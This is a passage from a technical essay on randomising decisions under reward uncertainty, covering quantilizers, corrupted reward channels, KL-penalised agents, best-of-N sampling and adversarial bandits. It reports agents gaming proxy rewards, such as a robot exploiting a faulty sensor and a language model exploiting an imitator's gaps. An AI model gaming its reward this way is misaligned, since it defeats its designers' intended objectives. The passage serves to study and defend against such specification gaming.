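Mertens and colleagues argue that harm can build up on several timescales within one problem. A toxic substance can injure a worker through a high dose in one day, a moderate dose over a month or a low dose over years. They trained agents to assign three employees to three tasks on each of 30 days. An employee's daily dose is the task's toxicity × (1 − the employee's skill), plus random noise, and never falls below zero. The average doses before noise are as follows.

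| | Task 1 (toxicity 70) | Task 2 (toxicity 25) | Task 3 (toxicity 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 (skill 0.75) | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Employee 2 (skill 0.60) | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Employee 3 (skill 0.20) | 56 | 20 | 8 |

The utility function adds up a score between 0 and 1 for each employee. The score falls along an S-shaped curve as the dose rises, passing through 1/2 at a threshold. For RSR the threshold is a daily dose of 25, and for ESR and SER it is a 30-day total of 400. Mertens and colleagues also trained an agent on a combined criterion, the product of the daily, monthly and long-run utilities. They used a different learning algorithm for each criterion, with three random seeds, and compared the doses over 50 runs of the resulting policies.

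The ESR agent moved employees between tasks and kept each one's monthly dose near 400, although some daily doses exceeded the limit. The SER agent rotated employees 1 and 2 to keep them below 400 and, in the paper's word, "sacrificed" employee 3. The RSR agent avoided switching and kept employees on tasks that suited their skills. The agent with the combined criterion put employee 3 on the most toxic task even more often than the SER agent did.

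The RSR schedule is the clearest example of what can be missed on a short timescale. If every employee stays on the task that suits them, the average daily doses are 17.5, 10 and 8, all well below 25. But 30 days at 17.5 add up to 525, so employee 1 exceeds the monthly threshold without an unusually high dose on any day.

The contrast between ESR and SER is less convincing. An employee whose total is exactly 400 scores 0.5, so the balanced schedule scores about 1.5. Leaving employee 3 on task 1 and rotating the other two through tasks 2 and 3 scores about 1.9, even allowing for the noise. This second schedule scores about the same under ESR and SER because the monthly totals do not vary much. The ESR agent's balanced schedule was therefore not the best one under ESR, and it may differ from the SER agent's schedule more because of the learning algorithms than because of the two criteria.

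One employee is sacrificed because the employees' scores are added up, so two safe employees can make up for one who is badly exposed. If the minimum score were used instead, the balanced schedule would score about 0.5 and the schedule that sacrifices one employee would score about 0. Moving to a longer timescale protects individual employees only if the utility function does.

### One person or many

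Suppose that a1 and a2 are treatments, exactly one of which works, and that each of 100 episodes is a different patient. A doctor who alternates between the treatments cures exactly 50 patients whichever one works. This hedges the total number of cures but not the outcome for each patient, who receives either the treatment that works or the one that does not.

Randomising can still matter to the patients before they are treated. If a coin is flipped for each episode, every patient has an even chance of a cure whichever hypothesis is true. Under strict alternation, a patient's place in the queue determines their treatment, so a patient who knows their place doesn't have that even chance. Alternation with a random start gives every patient an even chance and also fixes the number of cures at 50.

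Roijers and colleagues reject this kind of averaging for a system that recommends drugs. A policy might give one patient strong relief with severe side effects, and the next patient little relief with mild side effects. The average over patients could look excellent even though each patient found their own result undesirable. They also suggest that flipping a coin to decide a patient's treatment may be inappropriate in itself.

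The economist Charles Manski defends dividing a population between treatments when nobody knows which is better, and uses minimax regret to choose the shares. Suppose treatment A cures 50 per cent of patients for certain, and treatment B cures somewhere between 30 and 80 per cent. If a fraction z of the patients receive B, the largest possible regret has two parts:

- If B cures 80 per cent, the planner loses 0.3 × (1 − z) by giving A to the others.
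- If B cures 30 per cent, the planner loses 0.2 × z by giving B to some.

The two losses both equal 0.12 at z = 0.6. Among 1,000 patients, giving B to 600 and A to the rest limits the loss to 120 cures, compared with up to 300 if everyone receives A and up to 200 if everyone receives B. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) makes the general argument that dividing the allocation leads to both types of error but reduces the maximum size of each.

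The maxmin planner gives everyone A in this example, because a 50 per cent cure rate is better than the 30 per cent that B might deliver. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* gives the general result that maxmin puts everyone on the treatment with the higher lower bound when each treatment's success rate can lie anywhere within its own bounds, whatever the other's is. Both treatments can then be at their worst at the same time, so neither protects against the failure of the other. In the two-action example, a maxmin agent gains from dividing its episodes because a1 and a2 cannot both fail.

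Regret also gives a reason to prefer an exact split to a coin that decides for everyone. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) considers a planner whose data carry no information about which treatment is better. Any rule that treats half of the population on average minimises the largest expected regret, including one that uses the data as a coin, but only treating exactly half minimises the largest expected squared regret. Squared regret also distinguishes the three schemes in the two-action example. All three have an expected average regret of 1/2 per episode, but the expected square of that average is 0.5 for a single initial flip, 0.2525 for 100 per-episode flips and 0.25 for alternation.

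Splitting a population between treatments means treating similar people differently. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that laws or norms calling for "equal treatment of equals" often prevent planners from doing this, and calculates the resulting increase in loss. In the example with 1,000 patients, the restriction raises the smallest achievable maximum loss from 120 cures to 200. *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (Manski, 2025) considers the possibility that a society prefers equal treatment for its own sake. A planner who assigns treatments by lot can answer that everyone had the same chances beforehand, but this will not satisfy people who want everyone to receive the same treatment.

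### Language models that sample between answers

A language model that serves many users can also divide its answers between conflicting preferences. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, treat the possible answers to a prompt as candidates in an election and the model as a lottery over them. They propose training the model towards a maximal lottery, one that no other lottery beats on average in pairwise majority votes. This is the maxmin solution of a game in which two players each pick an answer and the payoff is the vote margin between the two answers.

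The maximal lottery randomises only if no answer beats every other. In one of the paper's examples, Ana ranks three colours red, blue, green, Bob ranks them green, red, blue, and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by two votes to one, so the model should give each colour a third of the time. In another example, three of five people put blue first and two put it last. Blue wins every pairwise vote, so the model should always answer blue. In the game that defines the maximal lottery, the imagined opponent picks a rival answer rather than a person, so the lottery does not hedge against serving a particular person badly.

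Other proposals choose people or groups by lottery. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies random dictatorship, which draws one individual and deploys that person's ideal model. If the developer draws only once, that initial draw determines the model for every user. The paper also shows that one model can give each person the same welfare as the lottery, much as a half-and-half mixture can replace a coin flip, provided that the average of the individuals' ideal outcomes is achievable. Random dictatorship can still harm a minority badly, because most draws go to the majority even if its preference is weak.

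In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), the probability of each group's preferred answer depends on the size of the group. The developer cannot observe the exact sizes, so the algorithm calculates an upper bound for each and sets the probabilities in proportion to the bounds. If the bounds for two groups are 70 and 50 per cent, the probabilities are 58 and 42 per cent. Since the bounds add up to 1.2, the probability of each group's answer is at least 1/1.2, or 83 per cent, of the group's true share.

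These shares describe what a population of users receives. A user who asks one question gets one answer, and only a user who asks many similar questions gets something close to the mixture. The shares hold only if the model samples correctly. *Sample What You Say* (2026) reviews evidence that language models are poor random number generators, and that models trained to follow human preferences do worse than the base models they came from. If a model is supposed to choose between two actions with equal probability but picks a1 90 per cent of the time, the guarantee in the two-action example falls from 1/2 to 0.1. An external random number generator or a timetable would avoid this.

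### How people treat repeated ambiguous bets

People are more willing to accept ambiguity when they expect to face it many times. Liu and Colman (2009), in *Ambiguity aversion in the long run*, asked students in Taiwan to choose between an urn with 50 red and 50 green balls and an urn with 100 balls in unknown proportions. A correct guess of the colour would win 500 Taiwan dollars from the known urn or 600 from the unknown one. Each student chose once for a single draw and once for a series of 100. Other students made a similar choice between two marketing programmes, one with a 50 per cent chance of success and one with a chance between 40 and 80 per cent. The payoffs were all hypothetical.

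| Share choosing the ambiguous option | Single choice | Repeated choice |
|---|---|---|
| Urns, experiment 1 (69 students) | 31.9% | 50.7% |
| Urns, experiment 2 (118 students) | 38.1% | 53.4% |
| Marketing, experiment 1 (69 students) | 56.5% | 71.0% |
| Marketing, experiment 2 (125 students) | 37.6% | 68.0% |

In the second experiment, Liu and Colman varied the order of the questions, which made no significant difference. They also told the students that every proportion of balls was equally likely, which removes much of the ambiguity. The effect remained, so it may be partly a response to ordinary risk. The unknown urn paid 20 per cent more, and a long series makes it easier to accept a risk for a higher average payout. Liu and Colman themselves suggest loss aversion, or a belief that good and bad luck balance out in the long run.

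In the repeated urn choice, a computer reset the unknown urn before every draw, which resembles a reward function that may change between episodes. A fixed reward function would be like an urn whose unknown proportions stayed the same for all 100 draws. A person who always bet on the same colour could not then count on good and bad luck to balance.

Halevy and Feltkamp (2005), in *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty Aversion*, work out how much difference this makes for a risk-averse Bayesian who thinks every proportion of red balls equally likely and bets on red each time. With two draws from the known urn, replacing the ball in between, the probabilities of zero, one and two wins are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. For the unknown urn they are 1/3 each, because a win on the first draw is evidence that the urn contains more red balls. The average number of wins is the same but the spread is wider, so the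 bettor prefers the known urn without any special dislike of ambiguity.

The gap widens with more draws. Over 100 draws from the unknown urn, every number of wins from 0 to 100 is about equally likely, so the chance of fewer than 40 wins is about 40 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for the known urn. The bettor could remove the difference by flipping a coin before each draw to choose a colour, which would make every bet an independent even chance whatever the urn contained. Liu and Colman's students were also free to do this, since they would guess a colour before each draw.

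People see such a hedge only if they consider their choices together. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, studied a common experimental procedure in which subjects make several choices and the experimenter pays for one of them, picked at random. A subject who bets on red in one question and black in another may gain a hedge from the random payment, but only by treating the two bets as one plan. The results suggest that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects combined their choices in this way.

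## Rewards that do not add up across episodes

In the examples so far, the value of a series under each reward hypothesis is the sum of its episodes' rewards, so a single initial flip, per-episode flips and alternation all have the same expected value. Suppose instead that playing a1 in N of T episodes is worth f(N) under r1 and f(T − N) under r2, where f need not be linear. The agent still applies maxmin, but the expected value of f(N) depends on the whole distribution of N, so policies with the same state-action frequencies may no longer be equally good.

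### Diminishing returns

If each further episode that serves a hypothesis adds less than the one before, f curves downwards. With the square root, for example, 25 episodes are worth 5 and 100 are worth only 10. The table compares the square root with the additive case and with a function that curves upwards. By symmetry, the expected values are the same under r1 and r2.

| Scheme, T = 100 | f(N) = √N | f(N) = N | f(N) = N²/100 |
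|---|---|---|---|
| Single initial flip | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| Per-episode flips | 7.06 | 50 | 25.25 |
| Strict alternation | 7.07 | 50 | 25 |

With the square root, a single initial flip gives an even chance of 10 or 0, so its expected value is 5. Alternating guarantees √50, or about 7.07. Flipping in every episode has an expected value within 0.01 of that, because N is usually close to 50. No policy can guarantee more than √50, since √N + √(100 − N) is largest at N = 50.

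The table illustrates Jensen's inequality. Spread in N lowers the expected value of a function that curves downwards and raises that of a function that curves upwards. With the square root, a single initial flip gets 71 per cent of the value of alternation, however long the series is.

Economists often assume preferences sensitive to this difference. Kochov and Song (2022), in *Intertemporal Hedging and Trade in Repeated Games with Recursive Utility*, note that many models of asset prices rely on agents who, unlike those in the standard model, care about how risk is distributed over time.

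### Thresholds

Some projects are worthless unless they receive enough work. Suppose a1 contributes to the project that matters under r1, a2 contributes to the one that matters under r2, and a project succeeds only if at least K of 100 episodes go to it. The table gives the probability of success, which is again the same under both hypotheses.

| Episodes needed (K) | Single initial flip | Per-episode flips | Strict alternation |
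|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 51 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 80 | 0.5 | 0.0000000006 | 0 |

If each project needs 80 episodes, an agent that flips a coin before every episode succeeds with a probability below one in a billion, while an agent that flips once at the start succeeds half the time. With 10 episodes and a threshold of 8, the agent that flips every time still succeeds about 5 per cent of the time. This chance falls as the series gets longer, because the law of large numbers brings the share of a1 closer to one half, and the project needs 80 per cent.

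When K is above 50, at most one project can succeed in any run. The two probabilities of success therefore add up to at most 1, and no policy can guarantee more than the single flip's 1/2. When K is 50 or less, a timetable can complete both projects for certain. More generally, an agent should use a timetable if its projects' thresholds add up to at most T. Otherwise it has to abandon at least one, and a single draw can decide which.

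### Irreversible harm

Suppose that, under one reward hypothesis, taking a certain action even once ruins the whole series of episodes. An agent that takes the action with probability p in each episode, independently, avoids it over T episodes with probability (1 − p)^T. For p = 0.01, this probability is 0.90 after 10 episodes, 0.37 after 100 and less than 0.01 after 500. The agent is more likely than not to have taken the action by episode 69.

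With a single initial flip at the same odds, the agent has a 1 per cent chance of taking the action in every episode and a 99 per cent chance of never taking it. Over 100 episodes, the agent takes the action once on average under either scheme, but the risk of ruin is 1 per cent with a single flip and 63 per cent with a flip in every episode. To keep that risk at 1 per cent over 500 episodes, an agent that flips every time would have to take the action with a probability of about one in 50,000 per episode.

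Often the agent should never take such an action. Randomising makes sense only if refraining also scores badly under some hypothesis. Suppose that r1 still gives 1 for each episode of a1, while under r2 a series of 100 episodes is worth 100 if the agent never plays a1 and 0 if it ever does. A single coin flip at the start, between always and never playing a1, has an expected value of 50 under both hypotheses, and no policy can guarantee more. A fixed timetable guarantees only 0. If the agent instead plays a1 with probability p in each episode, it expects 100p under r1 and 100(1 − p)^100 under r2. The best p, 0.033, guarantees an expected value of about 3.3.

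### Quantilization

AI safety researchers ran into this problem when they proposed randomisation to protect against faulty reward functions. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considered an agent with a score U that leaves out things its designers care about. An agent that maximises U might find an action that scores extremely well only because U ignores the harm it does. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, starts from a trusted distribution D over actions, such as those a human would be likely to take. It ranks the actions by U and draws at random, in proportion to D, from the best fraction q. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, describes the quantilizer as behaving "like a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer".

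The safety guarantee follows from a limit on how much more likely any action can become, which Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states as a lemma. Discarding the worst actions and rescaling the rest multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most 1/q. Writing Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability of action a, we have Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Let C(a) ≥ 0 be the hidden cost of a. Then

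E_Q[C] = sum over a of Q(a) × C(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum over a of D(a) × C(a) = E_D[C]/q

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of the trusted distribution, and one with q = 0.01 has at most 100 times. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions and one has a hidden cost of 1,000, so the trusted distribution has an expected cost of 1. If the harmful action has the highest score, a maximiser takes it and incurs a cost of 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 draws at random from the 100 highest-scoring actions, so its expected cost is 10.

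A quantilizer hedges against a very large set of hypotheses, one for each cost function with a small enough average under D. The cost function is fixed before the action is drawn, and in the worst case it puts the cost on the actions whose probability the agent has raised most relative to D. The quantilizer limits the damage by raising no action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q.

### One draw over plans or one draw per step

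If the agent acts for T steps, it can treat each complete plan as one action and draw a single plan. D is then a distribution over plans. The derivation stays the same, and the expected cost is at most 1/q times the trusted distribution's, however long the plans are.

Drawing again at every step gives a much weaker guarantee. The probability of a sequence of actions and observations is a product of the agent's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for the observations. The environment's probabilities are the same for the quantilizer and the trusted policy, so they cancel when we divide one product by the other. Only the ratios for the individual actions remain, an identity that *InterQ-RL* (2026) uses in training language-model agents. Each ratio is at most 1/q, so

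Pr_Q(sequence) ≤ (1/q)^T × Pr_D(sequence)

and, summing over sequences, E_Q[C] ≤ (1/q)^T × E_D[C]. With q = 0.1 and 10 steps, the factor is ten billion, compared with 10 for a single draw.

The bound can be exact when the harm requires a combination of steps. Suppose the trusted policy chooses evenly among 10 actions at each of 5 steps, and harm results only if the agent takes the highest-scoring action every time. The trusted policy does this once in 100,000 runs on average. A quantilizer that keeps the best tenth of actions at each step can take only the highest-scoring one, so it causes the harm in every run. If it instead draws once from the best tenth of complete plans, the probability of harm is at most one in 10,000.

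For costs that add up, the growth disappears in simple cases. If the steps are separate tasks and the cost of each depends only on the action taken there, the expected cost of each step is at most 1/q times the trusted one, so the total expected cost is also at most 1/q times the trusted total.

A single ruinous action is an intermediate case. Suppose the trusted policy takes it with probability 0.0001 at each step, so that the risk of ruin over 100 steps is just under 1 per cent. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that draws at each step may take the action with probability 0.01 each time, which raises the risk over 100 steps to 63 per cent. A single draw over whole plans with the same q does no better. Nearly 1 per cent of the trusted plans contain the ruinous action, and if it scores very highly, those plans make up almost all of the best 1 per cent. Drawing once over plans is much safer than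 drawing at each step when harm takes several unusual steps in a row, but it offers little protection when a single high-scoring step is enough.

The single draw also gives the agent less power to improve on the trusted policy. With q = 0.1, it improves on human plans roughly as much as someone who watches ten complete attempts and copies the best. To keep the same overall factor of 10, an agent that draws at each of 100 steps has to set q to 0.1^(1/100), or 0.977, at each step. It then discards only the worst 2.3 per cent of actions each time, so it does little more than imitate. MIRI's announcement acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers "behave poorly in repeated games".

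Carey's analysis shows that the guarantee also depends on the range of the hidden part of the reward. It holds if the hidden part has an upper limit, as it does when the score can only overlook harm. If the hidden part can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, a quantilizer has no guarantee, and only pure imitation is safe. Large hidden benefits and harms may offset one another under the trusted distribution, but selecting by U can discard the benefits while keeping the harms.

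Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks, treating whole policies as the actions. In one, a car had to climb out of a valley, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. The quantilizers were neural networks that imitated the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. In all three tasks, they did better on the true reward than agents trained to maximise the proxy. But only the most selective quantilizer (q = 0.01) did substantially better than plain imitation of all the demonstrations, and only in a task where a one-legged robot hops forward. In the other two tasks, the car task and a pinball game, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Of the three tasks, the theoretical guarantee applied only to the pinball game.

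### A quantilizer that draws once and stays

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applies quantilization to an agent whose observed reward differs from the true reward in some states, called corrupt states. One of their examples is a household robot whose reward sensor shorts out under the shower and then gives the maximum reading, so the robot can score perfectly by staying there.

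Their simplest quantilising agent wanders at random until it has visited every state. It then draws once, at random, from the states whose observed reward is at least some threshold θ, goes to the chosen state and stays there for ever.

The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- At most m of the n states are corrupt.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, so there are no traps.
- The agent can stay in any state it chooses.
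- For every θ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction θ of the states have a reward below θ.

By the last assumption, at least (1 − θ)n states pass the threshold. At most m of them are corrupt, so the agent picks a corrupt state with probability at most m/((1 − θ)n). In the worst case it then earns nothing, and otherwise it earns at least θ per step. Its expected reward per step is therefore at least

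θ × (1 − m/((1 − θ)n))

which is largest at θ = 1 − √(m/n), where it equals (1 − √(m/n))². Since no agent can earn more than 1 per step, the long-run regret per step is at most 1 − (1 − √(m/n))². If 0.1 per cent of the states are corrupt, this is about 0.06. Everitt and colleagues prove that a Bayesian agent can have a regret close to 1 under the same assumptions, even if it treats the observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones. Such an agent settles on whichever state looks best, and that state may be corrupt.

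The figure of 0.06 is an average over draws. At the best threshold, the agent can have a 3.2 per cent chance of choosing a corrupt state, where it earns nothing from then on. When rewards add up, it could reduce the variation in its outcomes by occasionally drawing a new state, though this would require some travelling. But if visiting a corrupt state did irreversible harm, the agent would have only a 4 per cent chance of avoiding that harm over 100 such draws. The original agent would do no better, because it visits every state while exploring. The assumption that there are no traps rules out this kind of harm.

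The experiments show the effect of a single draw. Everitt and colleagues ran each agent 100 times for a million steps on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0, and one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9 each. With four goal tiles and θ = 0.8, the quantilising agent earned an average of 0.765 per step, with a standard deviation of 0.32 between runs. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, earned 0.009 and spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. An even draw among the four goal tiles and the corrupt tile would give a mean of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.36, so most of the variation between the quantilising agent's runs probably comes from that one draw.

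With a single goal tile, the same agent earned only 0.049. That grid breaks the last assumption, because almost every tile is worth 0.1. But choosing the goal tile or the corrupt tile with equal probability would still earn 0.45 on average, so the shortage of good states can't fully explain the low reward.

Randomising over actions instead of states can fail badly. In another example from Everitt and colleagues, one action leads to a good state and many others lead to the same corrupt state. An agent that chooses actions at random nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, while one that chooses between the two states at random has an even chance of reaching either. For tasks in which an agent can't get much reward by staying in one place, Everitt and colleagues therefore propose choosing at random among policies that get their rewards from separate sets of states. They call this version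 impractical because the agent would first have to evaluate every stationary policy.

### Later work

Researchers have since moved from random selection towards penalties for departing from a trusted policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares penalising differences from that policy in the agent's choices in each state with penalising differences in how often it visits each state. Small changes in choices can add up to large changes in which states the agent visits. In every environment tested, penalising changes in state visits led to better performance on the true reward. Penalties on choices were hard to tune in some environments, where they either failed to stop the agent exploiting the proxy or left little room for improvement.

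The trusted distribution has turned out to be a bigger problem. *MONA* (2025) notes that it is hard to choose both the right quantile and the right distribution. In practice, developers don't have a trusted policy written down, so they train a model to imitate one. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this can undermine the guarantee. In a new situation, a good imitator has to give some probability to actions that the people it imitates would never take, because it can't rule them out. If it gives such an action a probability of one in 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may take it one time in ten. The bound still holds relative to the imitator, but it isn't guaranteed to hold relative to the people.

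Cohen and colleagues analyse a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution differs from another. Over an agent's lifetime, this penalty is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, so it adds up across steps, whereas the quantilizer's ratios multiply. They prove that an agent can stay close to an ideal Bayesian imitator until something unprecedented happens, and then pursue nearly the maximum reward while adding little further divergence. More training data helps only extremely slowly, because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring. They also trained a language model with such a penalty and found that the model exploited the imitator's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour, with results they call bad but not catastrophic.

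Developers of language-model agents now use best-of-N sampling, a close relative of quantilization. The agent generates N candidate actions and a second model selects one. An action with probability D(a) appears among the candidates with probability at most N × D(a), so N plays the same role as 1/q. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), the agent does this at every turn. The paper is about improving performance, but the earlier derivation applies to its method. With 4 candidates and 20 turns, a particular sequence of actions could become up to 4^20, or about a trillion, times more likely. Selecting once among 4 complete sequences would limit the factor to 4. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) analyses selection among complete sequences using a learned safety score as well as a learned reward score. The danger there depends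 on how often the original policy produces outputs wrongly scored as safe, and how high their reward scores can be.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) addresses irreversible harm with caution instead of a random draw. The agent expects rewards between 0 and 1 but allows for the possibility of a large loss, −L. Once it has seen consistently high rewards, it has much to lose from an untried scheme that might lead to −L. It hands control to a trusted mentor whenever the value it predicts falls below a fixed threshold. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own policy never triggers an event of a certain simple, checkable kind before a mentor has done so, which means the guarantee no longer covers a harmful event of this kind once a mentor has caused it.

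## Rewards that change between episodes or can be observed

So far, the same reward hypothesis has held in every episode, and the agent has not seen its rewards. Randomising becomes more valuable if the reward function can change between episodes, because the changes can make a fixed timetable of actions do badly. When the agent sees its rewards, it can soon stop guessing what the reward function is, so randomising is less valuable.

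### A new choice in every episode

Suppose nature picks r1 or r2 again in each of T episodes. The agent still earns 1 when its action suits the current reward function and 0 otherwise, summed over the episodes. The agent's guarantee now depends on what nature knows when it picks. The table gives worst-case expected totals, assuming nature always knows which scheme the agent is using.

| What nature knows | Single initial flip | Per-episode flips | Strict alternation |
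|---|---|---|---|
| No flips (it fixes its whole sequence in advance) | T/2 | T/2 | 0 |
| All past actions, but not the current flip | 1/2 | T/2 | 0 |
| The current flip as well | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Strict alternation between a1 and a2 guarantees T/2 for even T when the reward function is fixed, but it guarantees nothing when the reward function can change between episodes. Nature can predict each action, so it picks r2 whenever the agent will take a1 and r1 whenever the agent will take a2.

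If the agent flips a coin once at the start, it plays either a1 or a2 in every episode, each with probability 1/2. If nature has fixed its sequence in advance, the agent's action suits the reward function with probability 1/2 in each episode, so the expected total is T/2. But if nature sees past actions, the first one reveals how the coin landed, so the agent expects 1/2 from the first episode and nothing afterwards.

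If the agent flips a fair coin in each episode, its past actions contain no information about the next one. Whichever reward function nature picks, the action suits it with probability 1/2, independently of all earlier episodes. Over 100 episodes, the total reward therefore has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5 against any nature that does not see the current flip. If nature does see the current flip, the agent earns nothing under any scheme.

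If nature observes past actions, the agent can guarantee an expected total reward of T/2 only by flipping a fair coin again in every episode. Let p be the probability that the agent plays a1 in some episode, given everything it has done before. Nature can choose the reward function that rewards the less likely action, so the agent's expected reward in that episode is min{p, 1 − p}. This equals 1/2 only if p is 1/2, so p must be 1/2 in every episode, whatever happened earlier. If nature has to fix its sequence of reward functions in advance, the agent only needs to play each action with an overall probability of 1/2 in each episode, and it can do this by flipping once and using the result in every episode.

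The agent could draw all T actions at the start of the series and work through the list, provided that nature never sees it. If the agent uses a pseudo-random number generator and nature knows the seed, the agent is no better off than one that alternates.

If the reward function changes only occasionally, alternation still works fairly well. With k changes, the T episodes split into k + 1 runs that each have a single reward function. In each run, alternation earns at least half the number of episodes, or half a unit less if the run has an odd length and starts with the wrong action. It therefore guarantees a total of at least (T − k − 1)/2, which is 45 for 100 episodes and nine changes.

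A timetable can also fail without an adversary. Yu, Mannor and Shimkin (2009), in *Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrary Reward Processes*, describe a task that moves the agent back and forth between two states whatever it does. One state gives a reward of 1 at even steps and the other gives 1 at odd steps. Over T steps, the agent earns either T or 0, depending on which state it starts in. An agent that alternates between a1 and a2 runs the same risk if its reward function happens to follow a two-day cycle.

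Grand-Clément makes similar distinctions for uncertain transition probabilities that vary over time. Nature may choose them before seeing the current state, after seeing the state but before the agent acts, or after seeing both the state and the action. If nature sees the action before choosing, some deterministic policy is always optimal, so randomising gains nothing. In a task with only one state, the three cases differ only in whether nature sees the action.

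### Identical and indistinguishable coins

Economists have used repeated coin tosses to study the difference between a fixed and a changing unknown. Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *IID*, use the abbreviation for "independently and indistinguishably distributed" instead of the usual "independent and identically distributed". Someone about to toss a series of unrelated coins, with the same limited information about each, has no reason to treat them differently, but also no reason to be sure that they are the same.

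In their model, the person holds a set of probabilities of heads for a single toss, such as all those from 1/3 to 2/3. The same set applies to every toss, whatever the earlier results. Nature may choose a different probability from the set each time, and its choice may depend on what has happened so far. This makes the set of priors rectangular, meaning it contains every combination of beliefs about the next toss and beliefs about later ones.

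Epstein and Schneider propose a test to distinguish the two attitudes. One bet pays 1 if two tosses give heads then tails (HT), another pays 1 for tails then heads (TH), and a mixture pays 1/2 in either case. Someone who thinks the coins are identical gains nothing from the mixture, because HT and TH are equally likely for any one coin, but someone who thinks the coins may differ should strictly prefer the mixture. The worst-case values for the range from 1/3 to 2/3 are as follows.

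| Nature's choice | HT or TH alone | Half of each |
|---|---|---|
| One unknown probability for both tosses | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| Two probabilities, both fixed in advance | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| Second probability chosen after the first toss | 1/9 | 1/6 |

If nature can react to the first toss, it makes a different result on the second as unlikely as possible. The tosses therefore differ with probability 1/3, and the mixture is worth 1/6. If nature must fix both probabilities in advance, its best choice is to give both coins the same bias. The tosses then differ with probability 4/9, and the mixture is worth 2/9.

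Epstein and Schneider's model lets nature react. They compare it with Gilboa and Schmeidler's earlier definition of independence, in which nature fixes its probabilities in advance. The two definitions assign the same value to any plan whose payoff at each date depends only on that date's toss. The values differ when a payoff depends on several tosses, as in bets on HT and TH. An agent's reward also depends on several tosses if the agent's action depends on an earlier flip. The single initial flip therefore loses its value when nature can react, while per-episode flips keep theirs.

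The law of large numbers also weakens. A person who thinks the coins are identical and knows their bias is certain that the share of heads will converge to it. Epstein and Schneider prove that if the coins are only indistinguishable, the person can be certain only that the share will end up between 1/3 and 2/3, and it need not converge. Someone who bets on heads every time is therefore guaranteed to win at least a third of the tosses in the long run. Someone who flips a fair private coin to choose a side each time wins each toss with probability 1/2, and their share of wins converges to 1/2.

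This person learns nothing from past tosses, because they don't constrain the next one. If the tosses all came from a single coin of unknown bias, 60 heads in 100 would be a reason to bet on heads, but in Epstein and Schneider's model the same result is no reason to do so when the coins may all differ. Likewise, past rewards don't help in a worst-case calculation if an agent expects its reward function to change arbitrarily.

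### Learning against arbitrary rewards

Research on adversarial online learning drops the assumption that only the worst case matters. The standard problem is a bandit, in which a player repeatedly chooses one of K actions and receives a reward. *Gambling in a rigged casino* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 1995) lets an adversary set each round's rewards anywhere between 0 and 1. The adversary knows the player's algorithm and past actions, but sets the rewards before the player's next random choice.

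They judge the player by its regret:

regret = max over actions a of E[sum over t of r_t(a)] − E[sum over t of r_t(a_t)]

where r_t is the reward function in round t and a_t is the player's action. The comparison is with the best single action in hindsight. This differs from the regret in Regan and Boutilier's criterion, which compares a policy with the best policy for one true reward function.

No deterministic algorithm can keep this regret small, because the adversary can predict each action, give it a reward of 0 and reward the others. Consider an agent in the two-action example that always plays whichever action would have earned more so far, and plays a1 if they are tied. The adversary picks r2, r1, r2, r1 and so on. The agent starts with a1 and earns 0. Since a2 would have earned 1, the agent switches to a2 and earns 0 again. The totals are now tied, so it returns to a1. It never earns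 anything, although a1 and a2 would each have earned T/2 if played throughout.

Hedge, an algorithm that Auer and colleagues adapt from Freund and Schapire, makes the same comparison but responds to it gradually. It plays each action with a probability proportional to (1 + α)^s, where s is the total the action would have earned so far and α is a small positive number. With α = 0.1 and two actions, Hedge plays an action that leads by 10 units with a probability of 72 per cent. If the agent learns the reward of every action after each round, and chooses α to suit the length of the series, its regret is at most √(2T ln K).

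In the two-action example, the agent can infer from its own reward what the other action would have earned, so this bound applies. It is about 118 for 10,000 episodes. Suppose nature picks r1 in 8,000 of them. Always playing a1 would earn 8,000, so Hedge earns at least 7,882 on average, while choosing by a fair coin earns 5,000. Whatever nature picks, Hedge guarantees an average of at least 4,882, because one of the two actions must earn at least 5,000. Hedge therefore gives up at most about 2 per cent of the maxmin guarantee, and it gains a lot when nature favours one reward function.

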